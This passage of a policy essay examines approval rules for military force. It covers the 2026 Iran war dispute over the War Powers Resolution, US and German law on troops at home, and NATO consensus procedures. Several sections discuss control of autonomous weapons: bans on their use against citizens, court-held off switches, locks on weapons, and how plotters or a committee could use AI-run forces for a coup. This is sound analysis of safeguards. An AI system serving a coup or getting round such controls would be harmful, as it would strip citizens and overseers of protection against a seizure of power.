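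Lasswell called this outcome probable but not inevitable, and he gave no date. Wartime emergency powers alone did not qualify, because they were not permanent or publicly accepted. The best evidence against his view would therefore be a country that lives under threat for decades but keeps its elections, its rival parties and a legislature that can refuse the executive.

He also thought rulers would need to keep up morale, because workers can easily sabotage an assembly line. Automated factories and armies would make rulers less dependent on the cooperation of workers and soldiers.

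### Hamilton and Tilly on war and power

Alexander Hamilton had made part of this argument in 1787 in *Federalist* 8, an essay urging Americans to adopt the Constitution. He wrote that people in constant danger of war eventually become willing to "run the risk of being less free", and that war strengthens the executive at the legislature's expense. His remedy was to reduce the danger by keeping the states united, so that they would not need large armies against one another. He compared this to Britain, which needed only a small army because it was an island with a strong navy.

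In *Federalist* 70 Hamilton argued for a single president, writing that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group. He added that a council with a share in executive power could paralyse the government in an emergency, and that the public would not know whom to blame for mistakes. Both objections apply to a panel of approvers. But Hamilton was defending one person's command of a war, and in *Federalist* 69 he pointed out that the power to declare war belonged to the legislature. His position is compatible with requiring several people to approve a new war and having one person command it once it has begun.

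The sociologist Charles Tilly explained how war built European states. Rulers needed money and men to fight, so they created tax offices and officials to collect both. Their subjects resisted, so rulers often had to bargain, for instance by giving assemblies a say over taxes. War concentrated force in the ruler's hands, but it also gave some power to the people who paid and fought. A ruler with an automated army would need fewer soldiers and might concede less, though he would still need money.

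In a 1985 essay, Tilly compared governments to protection rackets. A racketeer charges shopkeepers for protection against damage he would otherwise cause himself, and a government does something similar when it exaggerates or provokes the threats it offers to defend against. This is a reason for someone outside the government to check its claims of danger.

### Why the United States kept its elections

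Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) tested Lasswell's idea against the Cold War. The United States armed against the Soviet Union for four decades but kept competitive elections and an independent Congress. Its defence spending fell from about 14 percent of the economy in 1953 to about 5 percent by the late 1970s. Congress never adopted universal military training, the draft ended in 1973, and private companies made most of the weapons.

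Friedberg attributes this to Americans' distrust of central government and to a Constitution that gave opponents many chances to block higher taxes, conscription and industrial planning. He argues that these limits also helped the country militarily, because they led it to rely on advanced technology and nuclear weapons, a strategy it could afford for decades, while the Soviet Union exhausted its economy.

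This is one case, and the United States had an ocean on either side. Friedberg also writes mainly about what the state took from society, and less about who decided on the use of force. That authority did become concentrated in the president. Nuclear weapons let the country keep a smaller army, but only the president could order their use, and President Truman took the country into the Korean War in 1950 without a vote in Congress.

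An automated army could avoid some of the opposition that Friedberg describes, because voters notice when their children are drafted and a drone fleet doesn't require a draft.

### What statistical studies find

*Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. If the ordinary risk were 4 percent a year, it would be 7 percent during an emergency. However, governments also declare emergencies over riots and natural disasters, and a leader who already intends to weaken democracy may declare one for that purpose.

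In *Outside-In* (2010), Douglas Gibler argues that a threat to a country's own territory makes opposition parties rally behind the leader, who can then weaken the institutions able to block him. His comparisons between countries support this, and the pattern fits Hamilton's point about islands. But a leader who faces few checks at home may also be more likely to get into disputes over territory.

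By contrast, an earlier study by Michael Mousseau and Yuhang Shi (1999) examined political institutions around the wars of the previous two centuries and found little sign that countries generally became more autocratic as war approached. Overall, the evidence suggests that threats can help a leader concentrate power, but not that they usually do.

If threats do have this effect, they may raise both *d* and *s* in the earlier comparison, where *d* is the extra chance of defeat that an approval rule causes and *s* is the amount by which the rule reduces the chance of a seizure of power. A foreign threat alone therefore doesn't show that a state should drop the rule.

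### The American rule for starting a war

The US Constitution contains a two-branch approval rule. Congress declares war and funds the armed forces, and the president commands them. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war, but the delegates changed the word to "declare" so that the president could repel sudden attacks without waiting for Congress. This was in effect a defensive exemption. Members of Congress do not answer to the president, so the rule is multi-party approval in the strict sense, though only for starting a war.

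Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973, after years of war in Vietnam. NDTV's *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (2026) describes its deadlines. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The operation must end 60 days later unless Congress authorises it, though the president can take up to 30 more days to withdraw troops safely. The law also let Congress end an operation sooner by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but no presidential signature.

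In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled against other legislative vetoes, which put that last power in doubt. Congress then added a faster route for ordinary legislation, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can block an override. The 60-day limit still formally requires consent, but if a president ignores it, Congress has to object, which usually takes a two-thirds majority.

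Courts have done little to enforce the 60-day limit. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, and an appeals court ruled in 2000 that the members of Congress who sued President Clinton over it lacked standing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act’s constitutionality*. POGO's *Trump Must Justify Iran War to Congress Now* notes that the Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers advise the president, accepted in 1980 that Congress could impose the deadline. But in 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past 60 days, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities".

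### The legal dispute over the Iran war

President Trump attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and notified Congress on 2 March, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline fell on 1 May (CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices*). His notification relied on the president's constitutional power to conduct foreign relations, according to Vesti.bg's *Законът за 60-те дни и войната на Доналд Тръмп*. In January, Vice President Vance had dismissed the resolution as unconstitutional.

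The OLC lets a president use force without Congress if the operation serves an important national interest and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" fall short of war. One speaker at a discussion summarised in Brookings' *Using military force in Iran* observed that the list of accepted interests had grown so long that the first condition rules out little. The second depends on a forecast by the president who wants to use force. Trump predicted that the Iran war would last four to five weeks, but it was still going on nine months later.

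On 30 April, Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that a ceasefire that had begun three weeks earlier "pauses or stops" the clock (Rimmer, *Trump is supposed to get Congress’ approval*, 2026). The next day, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated". In the same letter, he called the threat from Iran "significant" (Reason, *Trump Had 60 Days To End the Iran War*, 2026).

In a letter that Senator Kelly's office (2026) published in June, 38 Democratic senators replied that the two sides had exchanged fire several times during the ceasefire. They added that a blockade is an act of war, and that more than 20 American warships and 200 aircraft were enforcing one. On 4 May Trump himself had said "we have a war right now". The newsletter Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* (2026) criticizes the theory more mildly.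 The legal site Just Security (2026) argues that the theory fails even under the administration's narrow definition of hostilities.

In July, after the ceasefire collapsed, Trump told Congress that military action had restarted. Senators of both parties questioned whether he was evading the law by starting a new 60-day clock (IANS, *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny*, 2026). Even that clock would have run out by mid-September. In November, while the two sides were still exchanging fire, Republican senator Josh Hawley argued that current operations did not meet the law's definition of hostilities (Hindustan Times, *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations*, 2026).

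On 23 June the Senate approved a House resolution directing Trump to stop the war, the first time both chambers had passed such a measure, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). It was a concurrent resolution, which administrations of both parties have considered invalid, and Trump ignored it. The Senate rejected another resolution against the war by 48 votes to 51 on 19 November.

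Some senators then tried to restrict funding. Rainey (2026), in *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*, reports that on 1 December they were negotiating a ban on using funds for force against Iran until Congress authorises it. The ban would restore the requirement for congressional consent, except for defensive operations. A president might still get around it because, as Senator Peter Welch warned, presidents can move money within the Pentagon.

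### Whether there was time to ask

Supporters of the Iran war say the danger left no alternative. Representative Brian Mast called Iran "a continuous ongoing threat" (Los Angeles Times, *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war*, 2026). Trump said after the November elections that he had had "no choice" (Weiss, *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes*, 2026). But Congress was supposed to decide whether the country had a choice, and a threat that has lasted for decades leaves time for a vote, even if it justifies a war.

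Congress can act quickly. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, and in 2001 it authorised force three days after the attacks of 11 September. The US government chose the date of its attack on Iran, and the usual three-day planning cycle for air strikes suggests that preparing the first strikes took at least as long as Congress took to authorise force in 2001.

According to Just Security, members of Congress from both parties introduced resolutions against unauthorised force in Iran on 16 and 17 June 2025, more than eight months before the war.

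An imminent Iranian attack could have left less time. Senator Adam Schiff says there was no such threat. In Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, makes the narrower point that officials declined to substantiate such a threat.

Surprise is a better reason for not holding a vote beforehand. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a public debate might have sent him into hiding. But that is an argument for secrecy, and a small panel could keep a secret more easily than the 535 members of Congress. Congress could also authorise a war without naming the date, as it did before the invasion of Iraq, but the authorisation would still warn the enemy.

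Trump probably didn't seek approval after the first day because he didn't think he needed it and nobody could make him ask for it. Congress could vote, but it had no physical means of blocking an attack. Neither speed nor surprise explains his decision. John Curtis, a Republican senator who considered the early operations lawful, wrote that 60 days were "fully sufficient" for emergency measures.

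### A test for claims of urgency

Four questions help to tell a real emergency from a convenient one.

A ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, but the decision to go to war with the country that fired it is less urgent, so the need for a fast defense doesn't justify letting one person start that war.

Anyone who claims that a decision is too urgent for many approvals should state how much time is available, how long approval would take, and what would be lost by waiting. If three approvers need four minutes and the target will still be there tomorrow, the claim of urgency fails. If the real concern is secrecy, a smaller or more secure panel may solve the problem.

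In August 1964 the Johnson administration reported two North Vietnamese attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second almost certainly never happened. Three days after that supposed attack, Congress passed a resolution that President Johnson used to fight the Vietnam War. Congress had acted quickly, but it had relied for its information on the administration, which wanted the power. People who approve the use of force need their own access to the sensor records or intelligence. If there is no time to look beforehand, they should see the records within days and be able to withdraw the permission.

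Power granted to meet a threat does not always lapse afterwards. Roman dictators normally held office for no more than six months, until Sulla ignored the limit and Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The 2001 American authorisation for the use of military force has no expiry date, and presidents later used it against groups that did not exist when it was passed.

| Case | What needed a fast decision | Time available | Who vouched for the urgency | When the power ended |
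|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching the Gravely | One interception | Seconds | The ship's own sensors | Standing permission to fire continued |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Protecting the ships | Days for a vote on wider force | The administration, partly in error | Congress repealed it in 1971 |
| After 11 September 2001 | Preventing further attacks | Days for a vote on a war | The first attacks were public | No expiry date |
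| Iran, 2026 | None shown publicly | Probably days or more | The administration, without published proof | The president disputed the 60-day limit |

The War Powers Resolution seems to pass the last part of the test because its permission runs out after 60 days, but a president can decide alone that hostilities have ended and later announce that they have resumed. Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer, suggested at the same Brookings session that Congress shorten the clock, define "hostilities", strengthen the cut-off of funds and give somebody standing to sue. An approval rule for automated forces could avoid arguments about definitions if its permissions expired at a fixed time, whether or not anyone said the fighting had stopped.

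## Separate rules for force at home and force abroad

A state could require many approvals for force against its own population and only a few for combat with a foreign army. Because a coup involves force at home, a strict domestic rule might keep most of the protection against one. It might also add little to the risk of defeat, since the speed objection is about missiles and drone swarms from abroad. But the protection fails if a commander can turn the forces meant for foreign wars against his own capital.

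### Proposals to ban autonomous weapons at home

Forethought suggests, more tentatively than most of its recommendations, a "hard line" against AI weapons firing on citizens. Fully autonomous weapons would be allowed to fight in foreign countries, but at home they could attack only foreign invaders and other AI systems. Only the human army would deal with an uprising against the government. Forethought warns that this rule could have dangerous edge cases, and wants many independent groups to test the weapons in a wide range of scenarios before any army deploys them.

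Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, proposes a similar ban. He would still allow such weapons against a foreign invader, but sees "no justification for their use against Americans". Ideally, he would extend the ban to law enforcement. He also wants the weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to senior officers. Developers could give a court or legal review panel an off switch, train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate oversight, or do both.

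A president could comply with either ban and still send remotely piloted drones into a city on his own authority, as long as a person confirmed each shot. To prevent that, a state would need multi-party approval for armed force at home as well as a ban on full automation. Robots can also help a coup without firing, for instance by blocking the doors of a parliament, so the approval rule would have to cover deploying them.

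### American law on troops at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to enforce the law at home, unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it. Federal prosecutors answer to the president and have hardly ever used the act.

Its main exception is the Insurrection Act of 1807. The president may send troops when a state asks for help against an uprising. He may also send them without a request if he judges that resistance has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He must first order the people involved to disperse, but he needs nobody's consent, and his authority does not expire. American law limits what troops may be used for at home, but mostly leaves the decision to one person.

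In June 2025 President Trump tried another route by taking control of 4,000 members of California's National Guard, a part-time force that normally answers to the governor, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. He relied on a law that lets a president call up the Guard during a rebellion, or when he cannot enforce federal law with the "regular forces". A judge ruled against him within days, but an appeals panel suspended the order and said that courts owed the president a "great level of deference". According to the Los Angeles Times article *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), another panel followed that ruling in a case about Portland, based partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted were false.

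The Supreme Court took a narrower view in a case about Chicago on 23 December 2025. It held, by six votes to three, that the law probably does not let a president use the Guard where he could not lawfully send active-duty troops (Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025)). The ruling was interim and applied only to Illinois. Trump then withdrew the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, and said that federal forces might return "in a much different and stronger form" (Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026)). Just Security notes that he could still invoke the Insurrection Act or claim an inherent constitutional power to send active-duty troops, though the court's reasoning creates new obstacles to both.

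On 23 October 2026 the appeals court ruled two to one that the Los Angeles deployment had been unlawful. Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the judges rejected the claims that there had been a rebellion and that courts could not review the president's decision. The administration had tried to drop its appeal before the ruling, but the majority refused, partly because this would have let it avoid a binding precedent and use the same arguments again, according to *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) from the conservative site RedState. The dissenting judge thought the court should have allowed the administration to drop the appeal.

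These cases show how much depends on whether a deployment can go ahead while judges are still deciding. In Chicago, a judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, and it stayed blocked. In Los Angeles, a similar order was suspended, so the Guard remained under federal control for about six months. A coup may take only a few days, so a court can stop one only if the troops have to wait for its decision.

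The rulings also made state governors more important, because a president who wants the Guard on the streets can still ask a governor to send it. Governors do not answer to the president, so requiring their consent resembles multi-party approval. But some governors agree readily. Minutes after the Supreme Court's decision, Louisiana's Republican governor announced that he would send hundreds of Guard troops to New Orleans (Lonsdorf, 2025, *SCOTUS rules Trump can't send National Guard to Chicago without governor's permission*). Washington, where a coup would most likely take place, has no governor, and the president commands its Guard. A deployment there was still under way in October 2026 on a different legal basis, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump’s California National Guard deployment unlawful*.

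### German law, and the 2026 change on drones

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is stricter. Apart from defence, the armed forces may act only where it expressly permits them to. At home they may help the police in natural disasters and "particularly grave accidents", and may fight organised armed insurgents if the police cannot cope. Once the government has deployed troops against insurgents, either house of parliament can require it to end the operation.

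A 2005 German law let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in February 2006 (*Abschussermächtigung im Luftsicherheitsgesetz nichtig*, 2006). It held that parliament had no authority to grant the power, and that shooting down innocent passengers violates their right to life and their human dignity. In 2012 the court's full bench relaxed part of the first objection and allowed the use of military weapons in grave accidents under narrow conditions (Federal Constitutional Court, 2012). The ruling on innocent passengers still stands.

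Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has also struck down the defence minister's power to decide alone, in urgent cases, whether to deploy the armed forces when a disaster threatens more than one federal state. *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013) explains that the whole cabinet must decide, even in an emergency. It also treats using troops or equipment to threaten or intimidate people as a deployment, which would cover robots that block a parliament without firing. The chancellor can have ministers dismissed, so the cabinet isn't an independent panel, but a coalition partner who disagrees can at least threaten to leave the government.

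In early 2026 parliament changed the rules for drones, after a rise in sightings since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The armed forces may now jam or shoot down a drone to prevent an attack or a particularly grave accident, although the police still have primary responsibility (Wacket, 2026, *Bundesrat billigt mehr Bundeswehr-Kompetenzen bei Drohnen-Bekämpfung*). The government's explanation of the bill limits this power to drones that apparently threaten lives or critical installations, when force is the only way to stop them (Bundesregierung, 2025, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*). The court's objection about innocent passengers does not apply because nobody is aboard a drone.

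The same law removed a step that the government called relatively time-consuming. When a single federal state asked for help, the defence minister used to have to consult the interior minister before sending the armed forces. The defence ministry now decides alone, can delegate the decision to military commanders, and informs the interior ministry immediately. The interior minister had no formal veto under the old law, which required consultation but not consent. The federal state must still ask for help, and its government does not answer to the defence minister.

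Parliament could not change the cabinet rule in this way because the constitution sets it. Simultaneous drone attacks on several federal states could therefore require a decision by the whole cabinet, while the ministry alone can decide on an attack on one airport, so the larger attack might get the slower response. Foreign military drones are an exception because the government counts shooting them down as national defence, which requires no request from a federal state.

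The authorities can seldom trace a drone's pilot, so they may have to guess whether it belongs to a foreign army or a local criminal. If the federal police see signs of a foreign attack, they must tell the armed forces. The armed forces then decide whether it is a matter of defence, and they gain more freedom to act if they decide that it is.

In September 2026, after a series of sabotage attacks, the federal government was discussing further powers with the federal states, including rules for private drone defence, according to *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026) on the aviation site aero.de.

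### Whether force at home needs machine speed

| Situation | Time available | Who could respond in time | Machine-speed decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked airliner | Minutes to half an hour or more | Several officials, if somebody tells them early enough | No |
| Drone watching an airport | Minutes to hours | Police, while the airport stops flights | No |
| Drone diving at a crowd | Seconds | An automatic defence with standing permission | Yes |
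| Gunman in a public place | Seconds to minutes | Police officers on the spot | No |
| Riot | Hours to days | Police, then troops after several approvals | No |
| Armed uprising | Hours to weeks | Troops after several approvals | Only against incoming uncrewed weapons |

Hijackings leave little time to respond, and delays often come from missing information. According to the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacked airliner and none of the other three, although the fourth flew for about 35 minutes after the hijackers took over. Removing approvers would not have helped commanders who did not know that a plane had been hijacked.

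Waiting can also lead to a better decision. In January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2006), the authorities knew just over half an hour later that he was confused and acting alone. He landed peacefully after they met his demand.

Attacks by gunmen are often over before any panel could meet. In an FBI study of attacks in the United States from 2000 to 2013, 44 of the 63 with a known duration ended within five minutes. Police officers at the scene can shoot to protect people without asking a panel, and a multi-party rule should not change that. They do not need an autonomous weapon to do so. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remotely controlled robot, after a stand-off that had lasted hours.

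In a riot, fast decisions to shoot add to the danger. At Kent State University in Ohio in 1970, National Guardsmen fired 67 shots in 13 seconds during a protest and killed four students.

The clearest remaining need for machine speed at home is stopping incoming uncrewed weapons, and a standing defensive permission can cover that. But an interceptor fired over a city may hit someone when it falls, so approvers might allow only jamming and nets there unless a drone is about to hit people.

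### How the separation can fail

A drone that hunts lorries behind a foreign front could hunt them on a motorway at home if somebody loaded a different map. Forethought similarly argues that general-purpose robots need the same safeguards as weapons if somebody could quickly convert them for a coup, because their capabilities matter more than their intended use.

Armies stationed abroad have in the past decided who rules at home. Roman law forbade a governor to lead his army into Italy, but Julius Caesar was able to do so in 49 BC with a single legion because his soldiers followed him. In 1936 General Franco brought his troops from Spanish Morocco, with German and Italian help, to fight the Spanish government. Neither man had permission, and those who could have refused it were unable to stop him. In April 1961 French generals in Algeria also tried to take power, but the attempt collapsed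 within days. Many of their conscripts had refused to join after hearing President de Gaulle on the radio, whereas machines would have followed the orders of whoever held their codes.

A government can also avoid the strict rule by calling its opponents foreign enemies. In March 2025 President Trump proclaimed that the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua was invading the United States, and used a 1798 law to deport people he accused of belonging to it. Federal judges disagreed about whether this was lawful. Under Forethought's hard line, weapons that treated such a proclamation as true could fire on people living in American cities. Courts may eventually reject a false label, but the appeals court took 16 months to reject the claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles. Treating somebody as an invader should therefore require as many independent approvals as using force against citizens.

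Forethought's exception for AI systems would let loyal forces use autonomous weapons against a plotter's robots, but it would also let the plotter use them against the loyal forces' robots without firing on any citizens.

Borders do not always separate a state's citizens from its enemies. Ukraine regards occupied Donetsk as its own territory and many of the people there as its citizens, but the Russian army is also there. A rule based on the border would restrict Ukraine's weapons where it most needs them. Russia also claims Donetsk, so both armies could call the same street domestic territory. An occupying state that treated occupied land as foreign would apply its looser rule to civilians who have no vote in its elections.

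It may be better to apply the strict rule wherever a state polices civilians, including on land it occupies, and the looser rule in combat zones the approvers have marked out. Some fighting would still take place in towns where both rules would apply.

A strict rule at home can slow down people trying to stop a coup. Plotters who have already broken the rule will not wait for approval, and they may arrest the approvers first. Spare approvers in other cities would make the panel harder to disable. Police and soldiers also need authority to defend a parliament or a court without prior approval, as long as this does not let them use autonomous weapons against people.

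### What barriers could do

A ban on autonomous weapons in a country's own cities can make a coup easier to recognise and resist, even though a law cannot physically stop a drone. Everyone could see a breach of the ban, whereas a breach of an approval procedure may stay secret for days. The ban would have to cover the police as well as the army, or a president could move the weapons to another department.

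Separate units would help more if they were far apart. If every drone with a range of 200 km stays at least 600 km from the capital, a plotter has to move launchers or build a base before the drones can reach it, and other people may notice. A separate home force of human soldiers could also resist him. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed in states with armed forces outside the regular army's command. She also found that creating such a force can provoke an attempt. Separation gives little protection if the president commands both forces, because he may be the one seizing power. The home force would have to answer partly to someone else, such as state governors.

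Location limits work only while nobody can change the software or falsify the drone's position. The Chinese drone maker DJI used to stop its drones from entering many restricted zones, such as those around airports. In January 2025 it replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot could dismiss. A military version would need to keep its map on a separate chip that neither the manufacturer nor the army could rewrite alone. False satellite signals could still make a drone over the capital register its position as abroad. An enemy could also use false signals to disarm drones at the front by making them register their position as at home. Checking the position against stored images of the ground, as some Ukrainian drones do, would make both tricks harder.

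A more direct approach is to use separate keys for force abroad and at home. Commanders could hold the keys for foreign combat zones, while weapons inside the country would stay locked until several independent people approved their use. If an invasion looked likely, those people could unlock weapons in a strip along the border for a few days at a time. The build-up to a large invasion should give them enough time to do this. The locks would delay a plotter who captured the weapons, but a skilled team that controlled the factories might eventually remove the locks.

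Amodei's off switch also suits force at home better than combat abroad. A switch that could disable the whole army would be an obvious target for a foreign enemy, who would need to capture or imitate only one panel. If the switch worked only inside the country and outside any open combat zone, the enemy would gain much less. The law would have to specify which court ruling the switch must follow. In Los Angeles, a switch that followed each court order would have stopped the weapons after the first ruling and started them again when the appeals panel suspended that ruling.

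Like any objection rule, an off switch fails if plotters jam the signal or detain the judges. For force used at home, a state could instead require the panel to renew its consent every hour, since communications there are usually more reliable than at the front.

Training the weapons to obey a court or panel would be riskier than letting people only switch them off, which gives those people much less power to abuse. Forethought warns that a committee could stage a coup if AI systems deferred to it fully. Judges cannot do that today, because soldiers would probably ignore a court that baselessly claimed to run the country.

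## How NATO combines unanimous consent with rapid response

Any of NATO's 32 member states can veto collective action, yet the alliance must respond to missiles and drones that can cross a small country in minutes. It manages this by applying the vetoes to plans, joint operations and rules for opening fire, and by deciding in advance who may shoot at an intruder.

### Consensus and silence

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, has one representative from each member. It decides without voting. According to NATO, members consult until they reach a decision all can accept, and every committee below the Council works the same way. Most of this is custom. Leo Michel notes in a 2024 paper for FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, that the founding treaty clearly requires unanimity only for inviting new members.

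Ambassadors often cannot commit their governments during a meeting. The Secretary General, NATO's top civilian official, can then circulate a text under the silence procedure. The text takes effect unless a government objects in writing before the deadline he sets. An objection normally sends the text back to a committee for more work. By tradition NATO does not reveal which government objected, though governments sometimes leak this information.

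NATO's silence procedure is an objection rule, so a government can't hold up the others by failing to answer. Suppose each of the 32 governments needs six hours on average to respond, with the same random variation as the approvers in the earlier model. Waiting for all 32 answers would take about 24 hours on average, and 39 hours to cover 95 percent of cases. A 24-hour deadline limits the wait to a day, and a lone objector would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. With a two-hour deadline, a lone objector would miss it 72 percent of the time, so the procedure suits decisions that can wait a day.

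Adding members also makes agreement less likely. If every government had an independent 2 percent chance of rejecting a proposal, NATO's 12 founding members would all accept it 78 percent of the time, but 32 members would all accept it only 52 percent of the time. In practice, diplomats consult member governments and revise the proposal before it reaches the Council.

That preparation seems to matter a good deal for speed. In *Time to React* (2014), the political scientist Heidi Hardt compared how quickly regional organisations such as the African Union and the European Union set up peace operations, and interviewed their ambassadors. She attributes much of the difference to informal relations among ambassadors, who can settle objections early if they know and trust one another. NATO gives a similar reason for calling its own process rapid. But organisations take weeks or months to set up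 a peace operation, so Hardt's findings apply to the political decision to act, not to air defence.

### What Article 5 requires

Under Article 5 of the treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each member must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". One government could send an armoured division and another could send field hospitals. According to FOI, the United States insisted on this freedom because Congress did not want to give up its power to declare war.

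An attacked state doesn't have to wait for the Council before defending itself. Article 5 refers to the right of individual and collective self-defence in the United Nations Charter, and states have that right whether or not NATO has met. If Poland were invaded, its troops could fire on the invading tanks at once, and neighbouring states could join them before the Council met.

The Council can act quickly when its members agree. It invoked Article 5 within 24 hours of the 11 September 2001 attacks, although the immediate effects were limited. On 4 October it approved eight measures that the United States had requested, including radar aircraft to help patrol American airspace. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council activated defence plans that let NATO's commander deploy forces to the east.

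### What the allies settle beforehand

That commander is the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, an American general who also leads US forces in Europe. The air defence network under him operates in peacetime. Its radars send data to operations centres, which can launch fighters that allies keep on alert.

The Council also approves rules of engagement, which specify when forces under NATO command may open fire. A government can impose stricter limits, called caveats, on its own forces. In Afghanistan, some allied officers complained that other countries' caveats left their own troops with more than their share of the fighting. The number of caveats fell after NATO commanders pressed governments to reduce them.

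In 2023 the allies agreed on new regional defence plans linked to specific forces, so they would not have to begin a war by negotiating who sends what. Those plans still leave several decisions to governments:

| Step | Who decides | New Council decision needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at an attacker in self-defence | The state under attack | No |
| Firing at a drone under existing NATO rules | The military chain of command, within national caveats | No |
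| Preparing forces and raising their alert level | The supreme commander, within powers agreed beforehand | No |
| Activating a defence plan | The Council | Yes |
| Invoking Article 5 | The Council | Yes |
| Contributing national forces to a war | Each government, sometimes with its parliament | No, but national consent is |
| Starting a NATO operation abroad | The Council | Yes |

National rules can add vetoes. For operations abroad that do not fall under Article 5, German law requires a simple majority in parliament and Hungarian law a two-thirds majority.

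NATO's strictest procedure covers the American nuclear bombs that allied aircraft would carry. According to a NATO factsheet that FOI quotes, a mission to use them needs explicit approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. These approvers do not answer to one another, so the procedure comes close to multi-party approval, though only for these bombs.

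### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, which lasted from 24 March to 10 June 1999, brought allied vetoes much closer to individual attacks. The Council had planned three phases, aimed first at air defences, then at military targets in and around Kosovo, and finally at a wider range of targets across the country. The Council never formally approved the third phase, but within about a week the allies informally agreed to widen the second.

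Governments also reviewed sensitive targets one by one. Accounts differ, but FOI concludes that the governments directly concerned mostly settled their disagreements outside the Council. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told a Senate committee in October 1999 that he would have hit Belgrade hard on the first night. He thought gradual bombing let the Yugoslav leadership get used to the attacks. In the first weeks, while the bombing was still limited, Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of people out of Kosovo.

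Short's judgement is serious evidence that the approvals hurt the military campaign, but they were not the only cause of the slow start. Many officials had expected the war to last a few days, and planners had only 169 targets ready when it began, compared with more than 970 by the end. No public record seems to show how much sooner the war would have ended with faster approvals.

The supreme commander at the time, Wesley Clark, treated keeping the allies together as one of the campaign's aims, and the silence procedure helped. Polls found that 95 percent of Greeks opposed the intervention, yet their government let the decision pass and kept its own forces out of combat missions. A rule requiring Greece to vote yes might have prevented the campaign. Michel says few experts dispute that NATO's consensus rule helped more than it hindered.

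The United States flew stealth bombers and fired cruise missiles under separate American orders, outside the allied process, so its allies had less control over those attacks than over the rest.

### Turkey, 2003

In February 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, NATO considered a proposal to plan the defence of Turkey against an Iraqi attack. France, Germany and Belgium objected that agreeing would imply that Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors and would create a pretext for war (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

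The Secretary General, George Robertson, put the proposal under the silence procedure, and the three governments sent written objections before the deadline on 10 February. On 16 February Germany and Belgium accepted a compromise that moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left NATO's military structure in 1966. The committee quickly approved the planning, and the first NATO radar aircraft reached Turkey on 26 February, more than three weeks before the invasion.

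The block therefore lasted six days and probably did Turkey no military harm. Allies could also help without NATO's approval. The Netherlands had already promised Turkey Patriot batteries, and Germany supplied missiles for them while still opposing the NATO plan.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, says that in the 1980s NATO also bypassed objectors by sometimes deciding by "consensus-minus-one" and recording the holdouts' reservations in footnotes. But the allies can no longer bypass a member the way they bypassed France in 2003, because France rejoined the military structure in 2009 and the allies dissolved the Defence Planning Committee a year later. A member that blocked planning today would be harder to bypass, so it is more important to have plans ready before a crisis.

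### Poland, 2025

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland over some seven hours. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s, supported by an Italian radar aircraft, shot down three or four of them. Most of the others crashed on their own.

The pilots had fired within hours. The Council's ambassadors met later that day, 10 September, after Poland asked for consultations under Article 4, which allows any member to raise a security concern. NATO counts nine uses of that article since 1949. On 12 September the alliance announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that brought more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border.

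This was a small test because the drones were slow and few. A mass attack would have strained the supply of interceptors long before anyone brought a request to the Council.

### The change of authority in 2026

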